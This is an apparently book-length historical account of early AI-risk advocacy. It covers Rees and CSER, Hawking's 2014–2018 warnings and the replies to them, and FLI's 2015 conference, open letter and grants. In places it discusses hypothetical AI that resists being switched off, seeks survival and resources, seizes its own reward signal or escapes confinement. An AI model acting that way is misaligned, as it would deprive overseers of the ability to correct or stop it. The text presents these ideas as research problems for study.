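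Tallinn provided early funding. Charitable foundations later paid for much of the research, including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a project on managing extreme technological risks. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust awarded £10 million for a separate Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, with Price as its director, and researchers moved between the two centres. Tallinn also helped found FLI, so the existence of both FLI and the existential risk centre is weaker evidence of independent concern than it might seem.

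CSER studies pandemics, environmental collapse and nuclear war as well as AI, and how one kind of disaster can set off another. Its work on AI is mostly about policy. The best-known example is a February 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, whose two lead authors were Miles Brundage at Oxford and Shahar Avin at CSER. In summarising it for the House of Lords that November, Rees said that AI would let more people carry out cyberattacks with less effort, help attackers do physical damage, for instance with coordinated drones, and make misinformation and surveillance better targeted. *Our Final Century* makes the same argument about viruses, and the argument doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own.

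In a 2024 report, Haydn Belfield of CSER and his co-authors, several of them from OpenAI and other research groups, argued that governments could control the chips used to train large AI systems, tracking them much as they track nuclear materials. Rees fears technologies that leave nothing for an inspector to see, so for him the training of the largest systems is a comparatively hopeful case.

### What Rees says about AI

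*Our Final Century* discussed machines that could design still better machines, the idea Good had published in the 1960s, but Rees gave far more attention to biology. His 2018 book, *On the Future*, listed AI among the technologies that give small groups a global reach. "The global village will have its village idiots," he told the Sunday Times in an interview that CSER reprinted in part.

He sits in the House of Lords as an independent member. In a debate recorded in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (Rees, 2018), he spent most of his speech on harms that were already visible. He said that an algorithm might help send someone to prison without anyone being able to explain why, and that companies were gathering records of everyone's movements and purchases. He expected machines to take over routine legal work, computer coding and some surgery, and he wanted governments to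 spend the resulting wealth on hiring many more carers for the old, the young and the sick, and on paying them better.

Near the end, Rees gave a reason to doubt that machines would soon match people. A game-playing program improves by playing millions of games very fast, but a machine learning how people behave has to watch them in real homes and workplaces, at human speed. He thought this barrier might never fall. Language models have since avoided much of it by learning from the enormous written record people had already produced. The barrier still matters for robots, which need experience of the physical world.

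In January 2026 the Lords debated a possible international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). In a speech on 4 June, printed in *AI Regulation Bill* (Rees, 2026), Rees noted that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate in physics, speak of "human extinction", and said this "may be an exaggeration". He was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence than about the breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet, which could cascade around the world. Earlier, on the podcast Keen On America, he had called himself "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and warned that society could collapse within two or three days of a network failure.

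In the June speech, Rees calls an AI takeover a science-fiction scenario and says no more about it. This is a thin response, particularly from Rees, because when Pinker told him that an extreme event that has never happened probably won't, he answered that one occurrence would be too many. Anyone worried about superintelligence can give Rees the same answer. He could still reply that his attention is limited and that grids and viruses are more likely dangers, but he hasn't argued for that ranking.

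### Machine successors

Rees combines this scepticism with a belief that machines will eventually replace us. In Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about *On the Future*, he described how this might happen. A few thrill-seekers settle on Mars, beyond the reach of regulators, and use genetic engineering and electronic implants to adapt their bodies to the conditions there. Their descendants become a new species, probably electronic, that no longer needs air or gravity and can travel between the stars. These beings might surpass us intellectually by as much as we surpass slime mould.

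For Rees, whether this would be a good outcome depends on whether the machines are conscious. If they are "zombies", machines that behave intelligently but feel nothing, the future looks bleak. If they are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". Faggella put the view more bluntly in the title of a podcast episode with Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. By Faggella's summary, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance of a richer future, not losing our species.

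Rees can consistently doubt a takeover within decades and expect successors over a far longer time. Cosmologists are used to such spans, and he has long argued that intelligence could still be near its cosmic beginnings. But he hopes that regulators on Earth will restrain the technologies that the Martian settlers use freely, while saying in the same interview that such rules are harder to enforce than drug laws and that whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere. If so, the successors might appear first on Earth, among people who never agreed to be replaced.

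Consciousness is also a difficult test to apply. Rees acknowledges that philosophers can't agree on whether an electronic machine could have an inner life, so nobody would know when to welcome machines as successors. A conscious machine might still be cruel. Whether replacement would count as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. The end of our species is a catastrophe under the narrower definition, which concerns humanity, whatever replaces us. It might not be one under Bostrom's, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, because conscious successors with good lives might preserve everything that matters.

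Tegmark shares the fear of a universe full of unfeeling machines and discusses it in *Life 3.0*. He and Rees disagree about how soon people could lose control, and therefore about what to do now. Tegmark expects that a superintelligent system would escape control, and he campaigns to prohibit such systems. Rees wants rules that guard against sabotage and accidents while leaving room for innovation. Spare transformers could help restore electricity after a cyberattack by ordinary criminals, which a ban on superintelligence wouldn't do, but they would be little use against a machine that could outplan the people installing them.

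## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2014 to 2018

Hawking had a far bigger audience than Rees and took the idea of machines escaping human control more seriously. From spring 2014 until his death in March 2018, he made much the same argument in a newspaper article, in interviews and speeches, and in a question session on Reddit. The sentence most people remember came from a conversation about the software he used to speak.

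### A film and a speech program

On 1 May 2014, while the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, The Independent published an article by Hawking, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. Only Hawking's name appeared in the headline, although Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, was the only one of the four who specialised in the subject.

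In a May 2014 article in The Independent, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and after that about economic upheaval. Further ahead, they thought machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend at first on who controlled it, and later on whether anyone could. They also thought AI might help end war, disease and poverty.

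They mainly complained that hardly anyone was studying the problem. They wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, we wouldn't just tell them to call when they got here. The comparison assumes what sceptics dispute, since a message from aliens would prove that they were coming. The article named four non-profit institutes that were studying the problem, including CSER and FLI. Its biographical notes didn't mention that Tegmark had co-founded FLI, or that he, Hawking and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out the advisory board roles five days later.

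Hawking's famous warning that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human ..." came on 2 December 2014, in answer to a question from the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones. Cellan-Jones asked about AI because Hawking's new communication system, built by Intel and the British company SwiftKey, used a basic form of it to learn from his earlier writing and suggest the next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said the primitive forms of AI built so far had been very useful, but a full AI would redesign itself ever faster, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't keep up.

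In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, Hawking said that genetic engineering might improve people but would take about 18 years to show any benefit, whereas computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. He also named nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses as threats to human survival, and he wanted colonies in space so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth.

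### From Reddit to the last book

Hawking signed FLI's open letter on AI research in January 2015, and in October he answered questions on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers, which contain the clearest account of his reasoning. Several questioners knew the field. One taught AI and regularly discussed with students why software has no evil intentions. Another, a biologist, doubted that a machine would want to compete with us.

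A year later, on 19 October 2016, he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In his speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he added two dangers to his usual list. AI could give the few new ways to oppress the many, and it could develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with ours. He may only have meant that a machine might have the wrong goals, but the phrase was unfortunate because it suggests the rebellious robot he had told the Reddit teacher not to worry about.

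In March 2017 Hawking told the Times that human aggression, combined with modern technology, might destroy us in a nuclear or biological war. He also wondered about a world government to deal with such threats, including AI, according to Abramson's *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* (2017). In April he spoke by video to a technology conference in Beijing. In the transcript published by a Chinese science site, *Hawking's latest speech* (Zhishi Fenzi, 2017), he apologises for frightening everyone and calls himself "at heart an optimist".

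The Beijing speech was also more technical than the others. Hawking said that existing tools for directing AI weren't good enough to control a superintelligent system. His examples were reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and simple utility functions, which score outcomes by desirability. He suggested that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and direct research towards the benefits of AI as well as its power. He was asking for a change of emphasis and didn't propose any ban.

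That November, Hawking told Wired that AI could become a new form of life that outperforms people, according to Emily Price (2017) in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*. Days later, he told the Web Summit in Lisbon that effective AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to civilisation, and that "we just don't know", according to Detrick (2017) in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*.

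*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. Its chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hawking, 2018), reuses the aliens from the joint article, who now send a text message, along with passages from the BBC interview, the Reddit answers and the Cambridge speech. The reuse is unsurprising, since Hawking composed text slowly, by picking words on a screen. But it means that his many warnings amount to one argument, parts of which he had written with Tegmark and Russell.

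### The argument step by step

Hawking began with an argument from physics, which appears in the joint article. Brains are made of particles, and no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, so human intelligence is not an upper limit. This is the step that a physicist can most easily discuss with confidence.

Hawking also gave a weaker, biological version of this argument. In May 2015 he told Google's Zeitgeist conference that evolution implies there can be no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's, according to Tech Monitor. He concluded that a computer could match either. But small steps can add up to a difference in kind. Eyes, which can form images, evolved gradually from patches of light-sensitive cells that couldn't.

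In Beijing he went further and said that computer victories at chess and Go showed there was no essential difference between a brain and a computer. He noted that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed. Penrose believes that human understanding depends on physical processes no computer can reproduce. A win at Go doesn't settle the disagreement, because a computer could outplay people without working the way a brain does. Hawking's argument requires only that machines get better results than people, whether or not they work like brains.

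Hawking and his co-authors credited I. J. Good with the idea that machines could keep improving their own design. Hawking thought the result might exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds a snail's. When a Reddit user asked how anything could be more intelligent than its creator, he answered that we are smarter than our ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These examples show that it is possible, but not that the improvements would come quickly or continue for long, and Hawking added nothing to Good's argument on that point.

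The biologist on Reddit objected that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and that nobody has to build a machine with that drive. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goal. But he credited Omohundro with the argument that an extremely intelligent machine would "probably" come to seek survival and more resources, because both help with almost any goal. Hawking's "probably" is more cautious than Omohundro's own claim about sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

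Hawking concluded from these steps that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He explained this to the teacher with an analogy. Someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, the ants will drown. The harm comes from pursuing a respectable goal without taking the ants into account.

The example of the engineer and the ants works well against the idea that a machine has to be evil to be dangerous. But the engineer already has the dam, the money and the permission to flood the valley, and the ants have no say. A machine would start with none of these advantages. The joint article says only that one can imagine machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons we can't understand. Critics largely dispute whether a machine could do such things before anyone stopped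 it.

The 2018 chapter ends with the question of whether humans can always pull the plug. Hawking left out Omohundro's point, which answers that question, and replied with an old joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it says, "There is now," and fuses the plug.

### What the headlines left out

The Reddit teacher complained that the press made Hawking out to believe in "evil AI", and Hawking agreed, with some justification, that the media often misrepresented what people said. After the Lisbon speech, for instance, the trade site Retail Customer Experience ran the headline *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017), even though its short article noted that he thought AI might be the best thing ever discovered. The journalist Lucy Ingham, who heard the speech, made the same complaint about headlines in general, and in *The Rise of Powerful AI* she quotes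 him as saying that AI "can work in harmony with us".

But the alarming part came from Hawking himself. The BBC's headline in December 2014 fairly summarized what he had said, and he repeated the sentence in Beijing.

Press coverage distorted Hawking's remarks about dates more. At the Zeitgeist conference he said that computers would probably overtake humans within 100 years, and that we must make sure their goals matched ours by then. The technology site Silicon UK reported the speech as *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015), though he had left open whether they would seize anything. His estimate was an ordinary view at the time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey in which leading AI scientists expected machines to match typical workers in most professions at some point this century,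 but found it very hard to say when. The estimate was also vague enough to be compatible with Hawking's later answer on Reddit, where he said that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know that it would, or wouldn't, come in their lifetime.

But Hawking's reason for the 100 years was poor. He relied on Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, but he gave the interval as two years at the conference and as 18 months in the book. Over a century, two-year doublings multiply computing power by about 10^15 and 18-month doublings by about 10^20, a hundred thousand times more. Neither figure supports his estimate without some idea of how much computing power intelligence takes and whether a lack of computing power is the obstacle.

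Hawking's warning about inequality got less attention than his warnings about extinction, although the World Economic Forum put it in the headline of *Stephen Hawking* (2015). He said on Reddit that if machines produce everything we need, everyone could live in luxury, or most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome. Unlike the extinction he warned about, this danger doesn't require superintelligence, and the owners would be at fault.

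### How people answered him

Most of the immediate replies disputed how soon the danger would come, and few said it was impossible. The BBC's report quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that AI would be a force for good. But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and said nobody could know whether it would help us without limit, ignore us or destroy us. Hawking repeated these three possibilities in Beijing and Lisbon, almost word for word and without naming Carpenter, and reporters quoted them as Hawking's own.

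Ben Medlock, co-founder of SwiftKey, which had worked on Hawking's speech system, thought that everyone in AI should welcome the warning. But he told the BBC in *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that the field had a record of over-optimism going back to Alan Turing, and that people should take talk of imminent full AI with "a big pinch of salt". His doubt about the timing counts against Hawking's remark to the Financial Times that AI could be a real danger in the "not-too-distant future". It doesn't address the rest of Hawking's argument, which concerns what happens if full AI is built.

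The moral philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who had just co-written a report on robotic weapons, also welcomed the debate. He told the BBC that automation had raised similar questions ever since artillery let soldiers kill from a distance. An academic writing in The Conversation shared Hawking's concern and noted that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had given much the same warning in 1967. The academic also worried about ordinary software that people already trusted with power grids and share trading, where an error could do great damage without any machine taking over.

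The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects great benefits from superintelligence, replied in Time magazine with *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that if AI became an existential threat, it wouldn't be the first, and recalled sheltering under his school desk during civil-defence drills in the 1950s. The world's survival of one danger is some comfort, but it is weak evidence that the world will survive a different one.

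Maggie Boden, who had worked on AI for more than fifty years, also spoke at the Leverhulme opening. She told the BBC that she had long seen the need for the debate but wasn't worried about imminent extinction. She feared that using robots to care for old and sick people might be dehumanising.

After Hawking's death, Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) raised a more basic objection. The article, from an American centre that defends human exceptionalism, argued that we can't by definition design an intelligence greater than our own, because no mixture of chance and fixed rules can create the information required. But a machine can take in information from the world, as people do, and chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them. The article also quotes a fairer criticism by the science writer Michael Brooks, who found the remarks on AI in Hawking's last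 book "curiously prosaic".

### What his fame changed

Newspapers were already writing much more about AI before Hawking's warnings began. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid people to label some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

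The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear in the whole period, fewer than eight a year, and they counted a mention if just one of three readers saw it. In a check on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the labels produced by this rule were wrong. These figures are too sparse to isolate the effect of Hawking's remarks.

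Twitter offers better evidence that famous people influenced public views of AI. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that people associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, an association that became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Because no disaster had happened, they attributed the change to experts speaking out. Hawking gave his BBC interview in that quarter, but his influence is hard to separate from that of Elon Musk, who had said in October that AI was like "summoning the demon", and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had appeared that summer.

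British press coverage seems to fit a later date. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reports that English-language news articles on the subject increased markedly only from about 2017, and that Musk appeared more often in British papers from 2015, alongside Rees and Bostrom. However, Nerlich searched for the phrase "existential risk", which Hawking's famous sentence doesn't contain, so the search could have missed much of the coverage he got.

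Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced warnings by prestigious commentators from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and complained that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Campaigners found Hawking's name useful. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, recounts telling people that the "Stephen Hawkings" of AI were worried, and then adding that so was the actual Stephen Hawking.

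Newspaper articles and tweets don't show how many people changed their minds, because what people published may differ from what the wider public believed. Measuring Hawking's effect on opinion would have required polling people before and after one of his warnings, preferably in a month when Musk said nothing publicly about AI.

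## How the Future of Life Institute began, and its 2015 conference, letter and grants

Hawking made the argument famous, but that alone didn't get anyone to work on the problem. Tegmark and Aguirre set out to recruit the people who were building AI. In January 2015, eight months after launching FLI, they and their co-founders gathered 79 people in Puerto Rico. By July they had a letter signed by many leading AI researchers, a list of research problems and about $7 million for grants. Tegmark and Aguirre had already tried part of this method in physics.

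### A model from physics

In October 2005 Tegmark launched the Foundational Questions Institute, which he and Aguirre ran together. It funded physicists to study questions that governments seldom fund because the work may lead nowhere, such as why time runs in one direction or whether the laws of nature are specially suited to life. Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005) reported that the John Templeton Foundation, known for promoting reconciliation between science and religion, would provide about $6 million over four years. The first awards, in July 2006, gave 30 physicists $2.2 million, according to Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006).

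The source of the money worried some physicists. Tegmark said the foundation's religious interests would play no part in choosing grantees. Aguirre wrote in a comment on the blog post *Templeton Funding for Physics Research* that the institute had no scientific agenda, such as promoting or opposing string theory. He thought another panel of judges would have picked somewhat different projects. The institute has since awarded more than $29 million, according to FQxI's *About Us*.

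FLI's first grants worked in much the same way. A wealthy outsider supplied most of the money, researchers applied in an open competition, and a panel of experts chose among projects that would have struggled to find other funding. The physics institute could accept almost any answer to its questions, but FLI's founders already believed that advanced AI might be dangerous and wanted research that would make it safe.

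### Five founders and a launch at MIT

None of the five founders had made a career in AI. Two were cosmologists. Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, studied autism and language development at Boston University, and Viktoriya Krakovna was working on a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. Only Tallinn had already co-founded an institute on existential risk, CSER.

They launched FLI at MIT in late May 2014. The actor Alan Alda chaired a discussion among Tallinn, the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the technology researcher Andrew McAfee, and Hawking's co-author Frank Wilczek. The panel discussed personal genetics as well as AI, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014).

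The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quotes Tegmark as saying that the founders avoided the name "Existential Risk Institute" because they wanted to emphasize the positive. He was still open about the danger, saying in Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* that people made many mistakes with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, but that with human-level AI "we want to get things right the first time".

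### How the Puerto Rico conference worked

AI researchers had met once before to discuss these worries, with little effect. In February 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading professional society, held a meeting at Asilomar in California. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), most of the researchers there doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion and worried about raising unfounded alarm. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who helped organise the meeting, recalled the attitude as "it's all academic".

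Tegmark got a better reception, partly because of the people he recruited. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven scientific organisers, and Tegmark was the only physicist. Nine of the others came from AI, including Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier. Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig, were also on the list. A professor who had never heard of FLI would have recognised most of these names.

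The guests included academics, engineers from Google, economists, lawyers and people who had warned about superintelligence for years, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was a speaker. Tegmark told The New Yorker that these people weren't usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights.

A LessWrong user noted in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that the organisers kept the meeting secret until it was over. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could pass on what another person had said without permission. The Future of Life Institute wanted candid and constructive discussion, according to its *AI conference* (2015). Bostrom told The New Yorker that academics had avoided the subject of AI risk because they didn't want to be confused with crackpots. In private, researchers could admit to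 being worried, or change sides, without the press reporting it. Because of this secrecy, almost everything known about the discussions comes from people who wanted them to succeed.

The order of the sessions probably helped as well. Saturday was about the law, the economy and jobs, apart from two overview talks on the future of AI. On Sunday morning the participants discussed how and when anyone might build human-level AI, with the question of what would happen next reserved for the afternoon. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, didn't start until four o'clock. By then the participants had spent a day and a half together, including more than two hours each afternoon in small groups on the beach. Tegmark said that when the session started, people "were ready to listen to each other". Monday morning covered law and ethics,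 such as who should pay when a self-driving car crashes.

Nate Soares, who took over as MIRI's director later that year, arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines are a serious risk. But he wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he met "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He had a reason to sound enthusiastic, since MIRI was opening a fundraising drive the next day. Selman's behaviour is better evidence of such a consensus. Six years after the meeting at Asilomar, he was speaking about the intelligence explosion on the same platform as Bostrom, and by July he was one of MIRI's research advisers.

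The participants agreed that research was needed, but nothing suggests that they agreed on how likely a catastrophe was. Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an FLI text that Pressenza reprinted. That was up to 45 years away, so a researcher could make this guess without being alarmed. People who accept an invitation to such a conference may expect human-level AI sooner than their colleagues do.

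FLI held the conference from 2 to 5 January 2015, though some later accounts date it to 2014 or credit another institute with it. The confusion about the organiser may have arisen because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) claimed that one of its researchers had helped organise the event and had written the technical agenda. Tallinn paid for the whole event, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI spent about 5 per cent of its $2.9 million budget, or roughly $145,000, on conferences that year, mostly on the one in Puerto Rico.

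### A letter that sceptics could sign

By the end of the conference, essentially everyone there had signed an open letter, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its first full year (Conn, 2015). FLI published the letter on 11 January with more than 70 names (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). Over 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year, and the total later passed 11,000.

The letter is short and optimistic. The signers wrote that AI was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "risk", "danger", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear. The closest thing to a warning is a mention of avoiding "potential pitfalls". Tegmark and Russell had been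 much blunter in their article with Hawking eight months earlier, so the mild wording was probably deliberate.

The letter's wording allowed people who agreed on very little else to sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hawking, Rees, Musk and Yudkowsky among the signers. It also lists the neural network pioneers Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Oren Etzioni, the head of a Seattle AI institute. According to The New Yorker, Etzioni dismissed dystopian views of AI as a "Frankenstein complex" and thought the problem too remote to think about productively. He could still sign because the letter committed him only to the view that AI should do what people want and that research on this was worthwhile.

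A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer feared extinction. Newspapers and websites often missed this. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* quoted the letter's mild conclusion accurately, but its headline presented the letter as a warning.

### The research priorities

FLI attached a longer document to the letter, with examples of the research it had in mind. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a version of it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They began with economics, law and ethics, noting for example that if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, car makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the 20,000 lives saved. They then turned to computer science, which they divided into four parts.

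| Area | What the designer asks | Example from existing technology | Example from far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification | Proving that a system will stay safe after it rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can collect it again | A system that takes control of its own reward signal |
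| Security | Can an intruder manipulate it? | Preventing software flaws like the Heartbleed bug, which exposed passwords | Confining a system that nobody trusts yet |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a self-driving car back to its driver | Designing a system that won't resist being switched off |

The difference between verification and validity matters for much of what Tegmark did later. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ is a list of assumptions about the world and ψ is a list of requirements. Even if the proof is flawless, the system can still do harm because φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. For the vacuum cleaner, ψ is "collect as much dirt as possible", which a machine can satisfy by repeatedly emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the same dirt again. The designer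 should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against. Russell and colleagues added that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

Russell and his colleagues also described an obstacle for machines that improve themselves, and they didn't know whether anyone could overcome it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine that reasons within such a system therefore can't straightforwardly prove that a successor with the same powers will reason correctly.

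The four areas applied to both existing and future systems, which helped hold the coalition together. An engineer who thought superintelligence was absurd could work on cars under the heading of "control". MIRI had prepared its own list of technical problems for the conference, and Russell and colleagues cited it in the long-term part. But problems under the same heading could differ. A car has no plans of its own, so a driver who takes back the wheel needs only a clear signal and enough time. A system with the drives Omohundro described might resist, and good research on cars could fail to address that problem.

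Russell and colleagues justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. People buy insurance even though their house will probably never burn down, and they argued that a modest investment in safety likewise makes sense even if the chance of human-level AI is merely "nonnegligible". They noted that confident dismissals have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and Richard Woolley, one of Rees's predecessors as Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956. Confident promises have also failed, including Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

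The insurance comparison also overlooks that safety research may fail, whereas an insurer pays whenever the house burns down. Spending an amount *C* on the research is worthwhile if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the size of the loss and Δ*p* is how much the research lowers the probability of that loss. Δ*p* can't be larger than the chance of disaster, but it could be much smaller. Since *L* would be enormous and *C* was only a few million dollars, even a tiny Δ*p* would have justified the spending. The argument is much weaker as a reason to give up something far more valuable.

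### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research. Musk presented the gift as a response to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which appears in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He had compared AI to summoning a demon three months earlier, so his worry predated the letter, but the letter probably persuaded him that respectable scientists would accept the money.

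The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received about 300 grant applications requesting a total of about $100 million, according to its *AI grant results* (2015). Expert reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June to choose the winners, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 of them, about one applicant in eight. The smallest award was $20,000, for a project on teaching AI systems human values through human-like concepts, and the largest was $1.5 million. Half of the winners got $125,000 or less. FLI put the total at about $7 million, though the individual awards in its annual report add up to $6.7 million.

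Musk's money wasn't quite enough. He had limited this first round to $6 million, at $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year project that FLI chose would have left money unspent in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that had followed the process closely, added $1,186,000. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision and is the best independent account of the competition.

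That account is mostly favourable. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the panel was strong and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. But they thought the first round contained "significantly fewer" very strong proposals than FLI's summary had implied. They also heard complaints from applicants. Some couldn't tell which research was eligible, and FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. That advice may have driven away strong teams from leading institutions, who wouldn't write a long application for so little money. Only 12 of the 37 awards ended up below $100,000.

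"Independent" needs some qualification. Open Philanthropy disclosed that one analyst at GiveWell, the charity it then shared staff with, was MIRI's former director, and that Soares lived in the same house as two other analysts there. MIRI won two grants worth almost $300,000 in total. Funders and applicants who knew one another this well could easily have had the same blind spots, though there is no sign of favouritism and these ties were hard to avoid in such a small field.

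### What four of the projects became

The $1.5 million, more than a fifth of all the grant money, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on the long-term effects of AI and policies that might address them. The University of Oxford said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* that the grant would help form the world's largest group working on the subject. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), The Anti-Catastrophe League's chapter on Bostrom, credits the institute with having seeded entire fields of study, though most of that record is unrelated to this grant.

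Russell got $342,727, the largest award for a single research project, to study how machines could learn what people value by watching them. For example, a robot told to clean the bathroom might use a white dress as a rag. Its owner never said that the dress mattered more than the bathroom, but a robot that had seen how people treat their clothes could have worked it out. The method usually assumes that people choose well. A driver who takes a slow route may simply not know the fast one, and a machine that ignores this will conclude that the driver prefers the slow one. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on that problem, and on habits such as procrastination and addiction. In 2016 a new research centre at Berkeley took up Russell's approach, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes. Russell had published on the idea as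 early as 1998, so FLI funded the growth of an existing idea.

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received $50,000. He wanted a machine that would predict what its operator would have done if asked, and act on that prediction. This was a middle course between asking the operator about every decision and pursuing a goal unsupervised. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the difficulties he saw: the machine might predict wrongly, and the operator might not understand the task well enough to judge. Christiano later went to OpenAI, where he helped develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Companies now use descendants of this method to train chatbots, but the problem of operators who don't understand the task well enough to judge is still unsolved.

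AI Impacts, a project run by Katja Grace that studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), this and a smaller grant from Oxford paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, plus a little extra for workshops and the website. AI Impacts went on to run some of the largest surveys of what AI researchers expect.

### Did the programme make safety research respectable?

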